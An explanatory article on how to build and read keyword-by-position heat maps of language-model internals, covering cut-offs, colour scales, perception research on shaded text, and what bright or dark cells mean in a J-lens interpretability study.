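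Averaging probabilities can give the last layers too much influence. Brunello and colleagues found that probabilities in Mistral 7B, an open model, jumped between the intermediate layers and the last ones. If one word has a probability of 0.02 in the first 30 of 32 layers and zero in the last two, and another has zero in the first 30 and 0.9 in the last two, their averages are about 0.019 and 0.056. The second word then looks three times as strong, although it appears in only two layers.

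"Median over layers" can mean two things. A researcher can rank the words in each layer and take the median of each word's ranks, as in the example above. In an experiment on role-play, Gurnee and colleagues instead took each word's median log-probability over the layers and then ranked the words by it. Suppose B has the same probability in every layer, and each word that outranks it does so in only one layer. Each of those words has a lower median log-probability than B, so B ranks first by the second method even though its median rank is 38.

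### Setting a cut-off

A top-25 cut-off includes rank 25 but not rank 26, and it doesn't distinguish rank 26 from rank 26,000. A's best rank is 12 and B's is 30, so neither makes the top 10, only A makes the top 25, and both make the top 30. A result that depends on one particular cut-off is therefore weak. Gurnee and colleagues repeated their count of listed words with a range of cut-offs and found the same overall pattern.

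Some grids apply a cut-off first and then average over many texts. In the top-25 grid of word lists, a word that alternated between ranks 1 and 5,000 would get a value of 0.5, and so would one that alternated between 24 and 27. Their cells would have the same colour even though the first word's rank varied far more.

### Turning numbers into shades

A shade shows where a value lies between the two ends of a scale. If each row has its own scale, the same shade can stand for very different values:

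| Keyword | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ice | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| fish | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 | 0.0004 |

If each value in the "fish" row is 0.1% of the matching value in the "ice" row, the "fish" row looks blank on a shared linear scale. Dividing each row by its own highest value makes the two rows identical, for example 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. This helps readers find where in the text each word peaks, but it hides which word is stronger. It also gives every row a cell at full brightness, even if the row contains only noise.

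Even with a shared scale, researchers must still choose how to space the shades. The next table shows the colour strength for five probabilities on three scales: linear from 0 to 1, logarithmic from 0.0001 to 1, and linear but clipped at 0.05, so that everything above 0.05 gets the full colour.

| Probability | Linear | Logarithmic | Clipped at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0% | 0.2% |
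| 0.001 | 0.1% | 25% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 75% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 92% | 100% |

The linear scale preserves proportions but makes the three smallest values almost invisible. On the logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase adds the same amount of colour, so a word with a 1% probability looks moderately strong. The clipped scale separates 0.001 from 0.01 but hides the difference between 0.1 and 0.5, so its legend should mark the top colour as "0.05 or more".

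A logarithmic scale also needs a lowest value, because zero has no logarithm. Lowering that value makes the whole grid brighter, even though the data hasn't changed. For example, if the researcher lowers it from 0.0001 to 0.00000001, the shade for 0.0001 rises from 0% to 50%, and the shade for 0.01 rises from 50% to 75%.

A logarithmic scale is often better for ranks. On a linear scale from 1 to 100,000, ranks 12 and 400 both get more than 99% of the full colour. On a logarithmic scale they get 78% and 48%.

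Values that can be negative, such as the change in a logit after patching, need two colours that meet at zero. With a single colour that runs from light to dark, a reader cannot see where increases end and decreases begin.

A cell's colour may measure something other than the probability of its keyword. In the tool that Brunello and colleagues built, the user can keep the same words in the cells but switch the shading from each word's probability to the entropy of the whole prediction, which measures how uncertain the model is.

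### Ordering the rows

The order of the rows can create a pattern without changing any value. If a researcher sorts the keywords by the position at which each one peaks, the brightest cells will run from the top left to the bottom right, as if the model had gone through the words one after another. Random numbers sorted this way produce the same diagonal. Sorting the rows alphabetically, or in an order the researcher fixed before looking at the scores, avoids this problem. A diagonal in such a grid reflects something in the data, although it could still be a coincidence.

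### KnowledgeVIS

*KnowledgeVIS* (Coscia and Endert, 2024) presents an interactive tool for models related to BERT, which predict a missing word in a sentence. The rows of its heat map are predicted words, and the columns are whole prompts rather than positions, such as versions of a sentence with different subjects. Labels cannot be one place off, because the model predicts the missing word at the gap itself. The other choices are the same as for a keyword-by-position grid.

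The user chooses how many top predictions to retrieve for each prompt, and every word retrieved for any prompt gets a row. If a word is retrieved for one prompt but not for another, the tool fills the second prompt's cell with a crosshatch pattern instead of a pale colour, so that a missing value doesn't look like a very low one.

A hatched cell means that a word fell below the cut-off for the list of predictions, not that its probability is zero. Coscia and Endert used the tool on PubMedBERT, a model trained on biomedical articles. Words such as "ideal" and "standard" appeared for "therapeutic anticoagulation" but not for "anticoagulation therapy", which produced "costly" and "complex" instead. The researchers took this as a sign that the model's recommendations depend on the exact phrase. However, a word just below the cut-off gets the same hatching as one with a probability near zero,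 so a longer list might have filled some of the gaps.

The default colours follow a logarithmic scale because the models usually gave a few words high probabilities and many words low ones. The lightest pink marks the lowest probability in the whole data set, and the darkest marks the highest. Rows can therefore be compared within one figure but not between figures, because adding one prompt with a very confident prediction makes the other cells paler. Users can switch to a linear scale, which Coscia and Endert consider more suitable for comparing a few probabilities within one prompt. They warn that the logarithmic scale tends to make patterns more prominent but can mislead.

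Users can sort the rows alphabetically or by rank, and can first group words with related meanings. They can also filter the rows, for example to keep only words that are unique to a single prompt, which leaves one coloured cell in each row. In a screenshot with this filter on, the prompts would seem to have nothing in common because the tool had removed every word they shared.

### The J-lens viewer

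Gurnee and colleagues built an interactive viewer that keeps the layers separate. It shows the text above a table of the top word at each position and layer. Users can pin any words, and a heat map shows their ranks at every position and layer. Other panels list the full readout for one position across the layers, or for one layer across the positions, with line charts of the pinned words' ranks.

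In its example, the team asks Claude to count to five and introspect deeply, and Claude only counts to five. The pinned words include "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. They also include "thoughts" and "consciousness", which stay near the top until the final few layers, where the predicted next token replaces them.

Users can easily check in the viewer whether a bright spot comes from one layer or a continuous band, which would distinguish A from B. They can also pin a word because they have just seen it near the top, which suits exploration but makes false positives more likely.

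### How to read a keyword-by-position heat map

A reader should check how the researchers made the grid before looking for patterns in it. The example here is the grid of word lists by Gurnee and colleagues.

1. Find out what the colour measures. In the example, it is the probability that a word was in the J-lens's top 25. A value of 0.9 does not mean that Claude had a 90% chance of saying the word.
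2. Read the column labels and check which way they line up with the text. Each column in the example is a comma, so the state there follows one listed word and helps to predict the next.
3. Check whether each row stands for a whole word, a fragment or a pooled group of words.
4. Look for the rule that merges the layers. In the example, a word counts as present if its best rank between layers 38 and 92 is in the top 25, so a single layer is enough.
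5. Find the cut-off and the meaning of an empty cell. A word that always ranked 26th would be as dark in the example as one that always ranked 50,000th.
6. Look at both ends of the colour scale, and check that all the rows share it.
7. Find out who or what set the order of the rows. If the researchers sorted them by the scores, a diagonal is not evidence of a sequence.
8. Compare cells along one row first, because the word and its spelling stay the same there. A comparison down a column also depends on how common each word is and how many tokens it takes.

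## How accurately do people read colour and highlighted text?

Even readers who know the formula, the cut-off and the colour scale have to estimate each number from its shade. People do this less accurately with colour than with most other visual marks. When the colour highlights a word, their estimate also depends on the word's length, the words around it and how much they think the word should matter.

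### Colour compared with position and length

In *Graphical Perception* (1984), Cleveland and McGill ranked ten ways of showing a number by how accurately they expected people to read them. Position along a common scale came first, followed by position on separate scales. Length, direction and angle tied for third, followed by area, then volume and curvature. Shading and colour saturation (how vivid a colour is, compared with grey) came last.

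The two statisticians tested only the upper part of this ranking. In each of two experiments, 51 participants judged what percentage one value was of a larger one. Their average errors were 1.4 to 2.5 times as large for lengths as for positions, and about twice as large for angles as for positions. The statisticians did not test shading, which they ranked low on the basis of reasoning and earlier research.

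In *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested colour directly. They analysed answers from 105 people recruited online, who looked at one mark at a time and estimated its value as a percentage of the full range. Each person gave two estimates for each type of mark. The table converts some of the published error scores into approximate percentage points by subtracting a constant that the scoring formula adds.

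| What showed the number | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Position of a point on a line | 9 |
| Length of a line | 11 |
| Saturation, from grey to red | 15 |
| Area of a square | 19 |
| Lightness, from black to white | 21 |

An error of 21 points means that a reader might read a shade in the middle of the scale as 29% or 71%. The errors with area were regular, and correcting for the way people misjudge area reduced them from 19 points to about 9. The same kind of correction reduced the error for lightness only from 21 points to 20, so a designer cannot solve the problem just by adjusting how the colour scale maps values to lightness.

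The experiment may exaggerate the disadvantage of colour. Participants could measure lengths against a square frame that stayed on the screen, but they saw the full range of colours only before the trials began. A published heat map usually has a colour key beside it. The participants also used their own screens, which the researchers did not calibrate.

Lee and colleagues also asked 150 people whether two marks side by side were the same or different. When the marks varied in saturation, the smallest difference that people noticed grew steadily as saturation increased, so two vivid reds were harder to tell apart than two dull ones. For lightness, the smallest noticeable difference changed little over most of the range, then fell sharply near white.

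Readers see differences more easily at some parts of a shading scale than at others, so they can see groups that the data do not justify. Cleveland and McGill looked at a shaded map of murder rates in the United States, where the New England states formed a prominent block and five states in the deep South did not. Yet the rates within the two groups varied by similar amounts, 2.7 and 3.2 murders per 100,000 people. They suggested that differences were easier to see at the high end of the scale. They based this on their own impression of a map shaded with grids of black lines, and the experiment with plain shades found that discrimination was sharpest near white. In a keyword grid, cells that look like a block might likewise differ in ways that readers cannot see at that part of the scale.

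### How neighbouring cells change a colour

The same grey looks darker on a white background than on a black one, because the visual system judges lightness relative to the surroundings. Psychologists call this simultaneous contrast. In the following invented grid, darker shades stand for higher values:

| Keyword | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ice | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
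| fish | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The two cells at position 2 are the same colour, but the one for "fish" tends to look darker because it lies between pale cells. On a grey scale, contrast can cause errors of up to 20% of the whole range, enough to make 0.5 look like 0.3 or 0.7. Lee and colleagues showed single marks in their estimation task, so their figures do not include errors caused by neighbouring cells.

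Contrast makes an isolated strong cell look stronger and a weak cell inside a strong block look weaker. It also works between rows, so reordering the keywords can change how a cell looks even though its value and colour stay the same. Ware, Stone and Szafir (2023) explain in *Rainbow Colormaps Are Not All Bad* that lightness contributes more to the visibility of small features than hue and saturation do. A grid with 200 narrow columns therefore depends more on differences in lightness than a grid with five wide ones does.

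### Sequential, diverging and rainbow scales

A sequential scale runs steadily from light to dark, or the reverse, which suits probabilities and other values that start at zero. A diverging scale usually has a pale colour in the middle and a different dark colour at each end, which suits changes that can be positive or negative.

On a white background, people tend to assume that darker means more. Viridis, a common colour scale in scientific software, normally runs from dark purple for low values to bright yellow for high ones, so someone who skips the colour key could read a heat map that uses it backwards.

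Rainbow scales run through violet, blue, green, yellow, orange and red. Ware and colleagues list three standard objections: the scale's lightness goes up and down, equal steps in the data do not look equal, and the hues form separate bands that look like real divisions. The hues also have no obvious order. People asked to sort grey paint chips put them in order of lightness, but they disagree about how to order red, green, yellow and blue ones.

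The colour bands could easily mislead a reader of a keyword grid. If green changes to yellow at 0.5, a keyword that rises from 0.48 to 0.52 seems to appear suddenly at that position. A larger rise, from 0.30 to 0.42, might stay within the green band and go unnoticed.

Crameri, Shephard and Heron criticised rainbow-like scales and others with uneven gradients for distorting data in *The misuse of colour in science communication* (2020). One of their illustrations applies several scales to a portrait, an apple and a map of the Earth's temperatures, and the face is much harder to see in rainbow colours. Ware and colleagues answer that this is not an entirely fair test, because people use light and shade to see the curved surface of a face but do not need to see curves to read a temperature map. A keyword grid has no curved surfaces either, so the portrait is weak evidence against using a rainbow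 scale in a keyword grid.

Ware and colleagues also cite experiments in which people read values from a key most accurately with rainbow scales. In another study, rainbow scales worked better than grey scales for comparing distributions. The article does not give the size of these advantages. A plausible reason for them is that orange is easier to find on a key than one grey among many. The best scale may therefore depend on whether the reader wants to look up the value of a single cell or see at once which cells have higher values.

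Colour-blind readers still perceive lightness accurately, so a sequential scale that varies steadily in lightness works for all of them. A diverging scale from green to red is riskier, because its two ends can be equally dark. People with severe colour blindness see only about two hues, while those with milder forms can distinguish many more, sometimes including red and green. If a keyword's score changes by −0.4 at one position and +0.4 at another, some readers may see the same colour in both cells.

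### What changes the way people read shaded words

Most research on how people read explanations of language models uses shaded text rather than grids. The most common form gives each token its own score, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 online workers 150 short sentences from reviews, such as "Great Service, Thanks Don." The researchers told the workers that an AI system was judging whether the sentences were positive or negative, and that redder words had influenced it more. After each sentence, the workers rated how important one word had been to the system, from 1 to 7.

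The researchers chose the shades at random, so if long words consistently received higher ratings than short words of the same colour, it could not be because a real model had relied more on the long words. They then used a statistical model to separate the effect of each property from the others and from each person's tendency to rate high or low.

Colour had by far the largest influence, but five other properties also mattered:

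- Ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters, then fell.
- Words in longer sentences received lower ratings.
- Words with strongly positive or negative meanings received higher ratings.
- A word received a lower rating if other words in the sentence had stronger colours.
- Ratings rose as participants worked through the 150 sentences.

The F statistic, which measures the evidence for an effect, was 729 for colour and between 1.6 and 4.4 for the other five factors. This suggests that people mostly followed the colour, but F statistics do not measure how many points a long word gained on the rating scale.

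The participants' comments help explain some of the errors. One rated a full stop 3 despite its red colour, because they were "uncertain why the period at the end of the sentence would be important". This person confused the full stop's importance to the model with their own view of its importance. Another gave the lowest rating to a surname with almost no colour and wrote that the model "probably didn't even notice the last name". Readers may treat a very pale shade as zero even when it represents a small positive score.

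Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task. Word length, sentence length and the order of the sentences again affected the ratings, but the word's rank within the sentence did not. Capital letters now raised the ratings, especially when the whole word was in capitals. In a third study, 60 people rated English words coloured by real attribution scores from integrated gradients, and word length still affected their ratings.

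*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) is a follow-up study that used 150 sentences from Wikipedia. The team analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw scores from SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the input words. The next table compares the three earlier studies with the follow-up's random-score experiment, with participant numbers in brackets.

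| Property that affected ratings | English reviews, random scores (50) | German, random scores (25) | English reviews, real scores (60) | Wikipedia, random scores (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order of the sentences | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Colour rank within the sentence | Yes | No | Yes | No |
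| Capital letters | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Positive or negative meaning | Yes | Not tested | No | Not tested |
| Word frequency | No | No | Yes | No |
| Position in the sentence | No | Yes | No | No |

Apart from colour, only word length had a detectable effect in all four. The evidence is much weaker for properties that appear once, such as word frequency. The table contains 34 tests of properties other than colour, so at the usual 5% threshold one or two would probably come out positive even if none of these properties mattered.

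### The effect of neighbouring words

Jacovi and colleagues mainly asked whether the shade of one word affects how people rate the word next to it, such as "New" and "York" in "New York since". They compared neighbours that form a common phrase, like those two, with neighbours that do not, like "York" and "since".

When the scores were random, people rated a medium-shaded word closer to the score of the word on its left if the two formed a phrase. For example, a dark "New" made "York" seem more important. Unrelated neighbours on either side had the opposite effect, so a dark neighbour made the rated word seem less important. Simultaneous contrast could explain the second result but not the first, because contrast doesn't depend on whether two words form a phrase.

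In the second experiment, which used SHAP scores, neighbouring words also affected ratings, but in a different way. Within a phrase, the word on the right pulled ratings of pale words towards its own score and pushed ratings of medium words away from it. The team suspects the pattern differed because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words are related, unlike random scores.

The finding that neighbouring words matter is therefore more secure than any rule about the direction of each neighbour's effect. Two of the three significant neighbour effects in the first experiment were also close to the 5% threshold, with p-values of 0.038 and 0.049. Jacovi and colleagues call their work a "proof of existence" and limit their claims to settings like theirs.

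They question whether explanations should keep scoring single words. One alternative is to score whole phrases, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes as a more natural way to represent a model's reasoning than isolated pairs of tokens. A single score for "New York" would stop "New" from influencing "York", but neighbouring text could still influence the phrase as a whole.

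### Bars and corrected colours

In their third study, Schuff and colleagues also tried two ways of reducing these errors. Each participant saw 50 sentences with ordinary shading, 50 with a bar for each word, and 50 with corrected colours.

The bars had equal widths and stood apart from the text, which removed the effect of word length because longer words no longer had larger coloured areas. Cleveland and McGill had described a similar problem with shaded maps, where Texas looks imposing because it is large and Rhode Island is hard to see because it is small.

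Bars did not remove the effect of rank, although the researchers had expected a fixed scale from 0 to 1 to stop people from judging words relative to the rest of the sentence. Participants also gave lower ratings overall with bars. Word length no longer affected the ratings, but the study cannot show that they were more accurate, because there is no correct rating for "importance".

An algorithm used the statistical model from the first study to correct the colours in each sentence, strengthening them for words that people were likely to underrate and weakening them for words they were likely to overrate. For "Horrible service.", the model predicted that this would remove all of the bias. With real participants, the correction stopped ratings from rising during the study, but it replaced the old effect of word length with a different one that was just as large. Corrections that work in a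 model of readers therefore still need to be tested with real ones.

Bars may also lose some of their accuracy advantage in a grid, because only bars in the same row share a baseline. When Lee and colleagues asked people to estimate the difference between two positions, the typical error was about 12 points if the lines started at the same place and 16 if they did not. The second figure is close to the 15 points for saturation, although estimating a difference is harder than reading one value. Bars may therefore help more with comparisons along a row than with comparisons between keywords.

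### Applying these findings to keyword grids

None of these experiments tested a keyword-by-position heat map, and perhaps no published study has. The findings on colour probably apply to such grids because they concern vision in general. Cleveland and McGill found no difference in accuracy between participants with and without technical training, which gives some reason to think researchers misread shades too.

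The findings on shaded sentences are harder to apply to keyword heat maps. If all the cells are the same width, long words don't get a larger coloured area, so the most consistent bias in these studies should mostly disappear. It could return in grids whose columns widen to fit their labels. The influence of people's own opinions seems more likely to persist, because every row has a meaningful label. A moderately dark cell might look more important in a row called "deception" than in one called "Tuesday". Neighbouring columns can also form phrases, and neighbouring rows often contain related words.

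The participants rated how important a word in the text had been to a decision, whereas a keyword grid often shows a readout of the model's internal state. The studies did not test whether people wrongly take a high readout score as evidence that the model used a concept, or wrongly read a row of bright cells as a train of thought.

Researchers could test some of this with Schuff and colleagues' method. They could fill a grid with random values, show it to two groups with different row labels, and ask both groups how strongly the model represented each keyword. If people rated the same cell higher when its row was labelled "deception" than when it was labelled "Tuesday", the label would have caused the difference. Asking whether each keyword affected the model's answer would also show how often readers infer a cause from colour alone.

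## What do bright and dark cells mean in a real study?

Readers can test an interpretation of a heat map on the 80-word lists in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, because they know exactly which words come before each comma. The published heat map covers the lists with four category blocks. Line charts give the counts for lists of unrelated words and lists from a single category. For all of these lists, a word counts as present if it is in the J-lens's top 25 in at least one of the middle layers.

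### Why a bright word need not be a remembered word

A word's row may be bright because the model is retaining information about that word, but there are other possible explanations, and each predicts a particular pattern. The table shows the row for "horse" in the invented list "cat, dog, horse, red, blue, green", with one column for the comma after each word.

| What the model does | cat | dog | horse | red | blue | green |
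|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers every word it has read | dark | dark | bright | bright | bright | bright |
| Keeps only the last two words | dark | dark | bright | bright | dark | dark |
| Represents the current category | bright | bright | bright | dark | dark | dark |

When the words were unrelated, the results were consistent with the model keeping only the last few words. At any comma, about six of the words read so far were in the top 25, however long the list had become. That is about 60% of the words read by the tenth comma, but only 7.5% by the eightieth. With the rows in list order, a heat map of such a list would show a narrow bright band along the diagonal.

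In the lists from a single category, nearly all 80 words turned bright before the model had read most of them, which fits only the last row of the table. At layer 79, for example, the readout already included "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean" after the single word "shark". After eight animals, animal words dominated the readout, whether or not they had appeared in the list.

The team's explanation is that the state represents the category, which can produce this pattern without the model storing any of the individual words. Suppose, using invented numbers, the state extends 3 units in an "animal" direction, and the word directions for "horse" and "goat" each include 0.5 of that direction. Both words then gain 1.5 points, even if the state contains nothing specific to either of them.

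The cut-off is another reason not to read a full column as 80 separate memories. Only 25 tokens can be in the top 25 of one layer, so a nearly full column must combine top tokens from several layers. About 14 of the 25 sampled layers fall in the middle range, so up to 350 different tokens can count as present at one comma. The six unrelated words also come from combining layers, since only one or two of them were present at layer 79 alone.

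The experiment does not fully rule out next-word prediction as an alternative explanation. At a comma in a list of animals, the next word is probably another animal, so a readout of the words the model is disposed to say should favour animals for that reason alone. The team reduced this problem by leaving out the final layers, where next-token predictions dominate, but they acknowledge that such predictions sometimes appear in the middle layers too. Prediction does not easily explain why words the model had already read also stayed bright, because a long list without repeats gives little reason to expect one of them again. Measuring at the listed words instead of the commas would be a better test, because the next token there is usually a comma.

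Whichever explanation is right, a group of related bright rows may reflect a single idea. In their instructions to an automated auditing agent, Gurnee and colleagues recommended treating the top words as a "bag of ideas" and looking for a family of words rather than one exact term. A reader who counts 20 bright animal rows as 20 findings greatly overstates the evidence.

Bright cells in the same column also don't show how their concepts relate. If "dog", "man" and "bite" are all bright, the reader can't tell who bit whom. The team suspects that the model may organise its concepts into relations or roles, which a list of separate words cannot show.

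### What happens when the category changes

In one example, the team listed eight animals and then eight colours. After the first colour, colour words dominated the readout and most of the animal words had disappeared from it.

In the heat map of the lists with four blocks, each category's words are bright throughout their block, even before the model has read them, so they form a rough square. If words became bright only once the model had read them, each block would be a triangle, because each row would begin at its own word. The first animal in a block stays bright while the model reads 19 more animals, but goes dark after a few colours. This counts against gradual forgetting, because the arrival of a new category clears the old words and the number of words in between matters much less.

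The dark cells after the change do not show that the model has forgotten the animals. The vectors at the earlier positions still exist, and attention can draw on them whenever they are needed to process a later token. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the model therefore does not have to carry everything forward in its current state. The row for "horse" can be dark at "blue" even if the model would correctly answer "horse" when asked for the third word. The grid shows only what the state at one comma favours, so testing what the model can still retrieve would require asking it about the list.

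### Words that light up because of an instruction

A word can also become bright just because the prompt mentions it. Gurnee and colleagues had the model copy an unrelated sentence. In the same prompt, they told it to concentrate on a concept, told it not to think about the concept, described the concept as irrelevant, or simply mentioned it. For concepts such as a type of fruit, a bare mention brought the word to the top of the readout in most trials, and telling the model to concentrate on the concept raised the rate only slightly.

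The concept appeared in the readout about as often when the prompt told the model not to think about it as when the prompt merely mentioned it. It appeared much less often when the prompt described it as irrelevant. The row for "orange" could therefore look similar whether the prompt asked the model to think about oranges, told it not to, or only mentioned them, and a reader would need the full prompt to tell these cases apart.

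Another experiment showed that a word can rise in the readout even when the text lacks the property it names. The model read a JavaScript function after being told to imagine that the code was in Python. The word "python" rose in the J-lens, so a heat map could have shown a bright "python" row above JavaScript code.

The team then checked whether the model had started to process the code as Python. They trained a probe to distinguish real Python from other code and removed the part of it that the J-lens could express. The instruction barely changed this probe's output, whereas real Python changed it a lot. The same pattern appeared for verb tense, part of speech and capital letters, with 24 texts in each group. Instructions typically raised the property's name in the J-lens by several standard deviations but changed the probe's output by about one or less, compared with three to six for texts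 that really had the property. A bright "python" cell can therefore mean that the model has the idea of Python available while the rest of its state still represents JavaScript.

### Dark cells for information that the model uses

The same experiment also produced the opposite result. A past-tense sentence moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, but the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. A reader with only the heat map would have found no sign of the tense.

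In the experiment with paired questions, the team asked the model for the next word, which it could get right only by using some property of the text, and separately asked it to name that property. "Adjective" appeared only when the team asked for the part of speech, which shows that a row can change from dark to bright even though the passage stays the same.

Another pair used a passage in the past tense. When the team asked for the next word, the model used the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the readout. When they asked when the events took place, "past" appeared at several positions. The passage was the same both times, so the difference must have come from the question.

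Four more pairs covered British or American spelling, formal or informal style, singular or plural, and tone. The property's name appeared at several positions when the model was asked for the property, but at few or none when it was asked for the next word. In the next-word case, the model still continued a British passage with "colour".

These figures shade only the correct label, so they don't show whether the model identified the right category or was only processing grammar. A question about parts of speech could make grammatical terms in general more likely, including wrong ones. Adding rows for the wrong labels would show whether "noun" and "verb" become as bright as "adjective" over the same passage.

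A test with line lengths gives a stronger example, because a row stayed dark while the model's behaviour depended on a precise number. The model read passages whose lines all had about the same width. When continuing a passage, it started new lines at roughly the right place, so it must have tracked the length somehow. Yet no two-digit numbers or number words appeared in the J-lens's top three. When the team asked how long a line was, the model answered "46", and such numbers appeared at 20 positions. When they asked for the first letter of the count, it answered "F", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although it never wrote one. Results from eleven passages followed the same pattern.

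The count entered the readout when the model had to report it or use it for an unusual task, but not when it only had to break a line. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that routine processing can bypass the words in the J-lens. However, "Spanish" was in the readout even when the model was only continuing a Spanish passage, and the team says it cannot predict which tasks will bring a concept into the readout, so this explanation is not a rule for reading dark cells.

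Some cells are dark only because of a cut-off. The same study counts a word as present if it ranks in the top three for numbers, the top ten for grammatical labels and the top 25 for the word lists. A word ranked 15th would count as present in the lists but leave a blank in the other two figures. "Past" ranked too low for a slightly looser cut-off to include it, but a reader can't tell that from the blank cell alone.

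### Concepts without a one-token name

The J-lens scores only single tokens, so phrases cause the same problem as long words such as "photosynthesis". "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as the separate words "prompt" and "injection". In a heat map with many rows, these two might be far apart, and a reader who doesn't notice that they brighten together could take "injection" for a medical term.

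Some operations also lack a one-word name. When the team analysed how Claude Sonnet 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, "doubled" appeared as a step between 21 and 42, but no similar word appeared for adding 7. The team suggests this may be because English has a single word for doubling but not for adding seven. The number 2 did not appear as a separate concept, even though it was in the prompt and the model needed it. A heat map would therefore have shown the multiplication in a row for "doubled" but not in a row for "2".

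The template lens, which scores whole words, can decode "blackmail" at a position where the J-lens shows only the fragments "black" and "ext". But it also misses words. The team tested it on transcripts in which the model's next word was in the lens's vocabulary. At the final layer, where that word should be easiest to find, it was in the top ten only 67% of the time. A heat map with a top-ten cut-off would therefore have shown dark cells for about a third of the words the model was about to write.

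For longer ideas, Gurnee and colleagues built the oracle lens, which uses two additional models. The first proposes short phrases for an internal vector, and the second turns each phrase into a direction. The researchers train the first model to find phrases whose directions add up approximately to the original vector. At one point in a faulty program, the lens's output included "delete keys while iterating", which describes a bug that can't be named in a single token.

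These phrases are easier to understand than a list of fragments, but producing them requires training two more models, which takes far more computation than calculating the J-lens. On average, the phrases accounted for only 31% of the rescaled variation in the model's states. They are also a poor basis for a keyword heat map, since the lens can describe the same idea in different words at each position. A researcher would have to decide which phrases belong in the same row, which brings back the problem of pooling variants of a word.

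### Early layers and crowded positions

In the first third of the model, J-lens readouts are mostly noise, so a grid that uses only early layers will be dark or meaningless for almost any keyword. The model may not yet have formed concepts it could put into words, or the J-lens may be unable to read them there. Gurnee and colleagues leave the question open.

One result shows that a cell in the earliest layers can be dark even when the information is present. The team gave the model sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a country. In the very early layers, the country's name did not rank highly in the J-lens at the country's own position, even though the vector there starts out containing little except the token's identity.

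A likely cause is that the J-lens directions at that depth lie in a small part of the available space, which gives the lens fewer independent ways to tell words apart. In the middle layers, the directions spread out over most of the space.

The model itself also changes at about the same depth. The researchers replaced the country's input vector with blends of two countries' vectors and measured, without using the J-lens, how close the state was to each country. In early layers, the state shifted smoothly as they changed the blend. From about 38% of the model's depth, it stayed near one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This suggests that the start of the readable range reflects a real change in the model, although a better lens might still be able to put some of the earlier layers' contents into words.

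A concept can also be missing from one position because something else occupies it. The team asked the model to copy a sentence while concentrating on two things. When these were citrus fruits and farm animals, words for both appeared at "ook", the middle of "crookedly", and neither appeared at "on". With citrus fruits and the calculation 3² − 2, the fruit appeared at "ook" and the answer at "on".

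To check whether this pattern held beyond one example, the researchers took the tokens where one task was in the top ten and counted how often the other was there too. The fruit-like concept and the answer to the sum shared a token 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control that paired readings from separate prompts. Two concepts without a sum shared a token 46% of the time, about as often as in the control (53%). Each task usually still appeared somewhere in the readout when the model did both. The largest drop was for the answer to the sum, which came near the top somewhere in the response in 95% of trials by itself and 72% with a second task. A heat map with a single column at "ook" could have missed an answer that was visible at "on".

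### What the word directions leave out

Even for a concept with a common one-token name, the J-lens shows only a small part of what the model represents. To measure this part, Gurnee and colleagues used prompts such as "Tell me about France". They recorded the state just before the model's answer and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts, which left a vector specific to the concept. They then approximated this vector as closely as they could with a sum of 16 J-lens word directions.

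The sum captured a median of 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, which here means its squared length. If a concept's vector is 10 units long, a part with 6.5% of the variance is about 2.5 units long, and the remainder is about 9.7. The part that words can express is therefore longer than the percentage suggests, but it still leaves out most of the vector.

Using more word directions could capture much of the other 93%, because the J-lens has more of them than the vector has numbers, and a sum of enough of them could reproduce almost any vector. But that sum would be useless as a description, because it would contain thousands of words with no obvious connection. The captured share also depends on the method, and it rose to roughly 10% to 15% when the team built concept vectors from prompts that only implied the concept and allowed 25 word directions. Although the captured part is small, swapping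 it changed the model's answers far more often than swapping the rest.

Sparse-autoencoder features give some idea of what the J-lens words miss. The team checked which features pointed mainly towards a few J-lens words. Excluding those that simply promote a particular next token, such features made up at most about 15% of the dictionary in any layer. Many of the others tracked details of the text, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation or the variable in a loop that counts down, and their top J-lens words were unrelated to these roles. A heat map would miss this information whatever keywords the researcher chose, and a keyword that responded to one of these features could suggest the wrong meaning.

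### Reading the same information in another way

A different readout can sometimes turn a dark row bright without changing the model or the text. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang et al., 2026) studies sparse-autoencoder features that the logit lens fails to explain. The logit lens compares a feature's direction directly with the words in the unembedding matrix, so it misses the feature's indirect effect, which is what later layers add in response to it.

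Query Lens adds these responses. For a feature with direction v and two later blocks, it calculates:

scores = W_U (I + J₂)(I + J₁) v

The identity matrix I leaves the vector unchanged, and J₁ and J₂ are the Jacobians of what the two blocks add. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms. The logit lens keeps only the first, v itself, and drops each block's response to v and the second block's response to what the first block added.

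Suppose v is (1, 0), and the unembedding entries are (1, 0) for the fragment "theless" and (0, 1) for "summit". The logit lens scores "theless" at 1 and "summit" at 0. If the only later block responds to v by adding (0, 3), the total is (1, 3), so "summit" now scores 3 and "theless" still scores 1.

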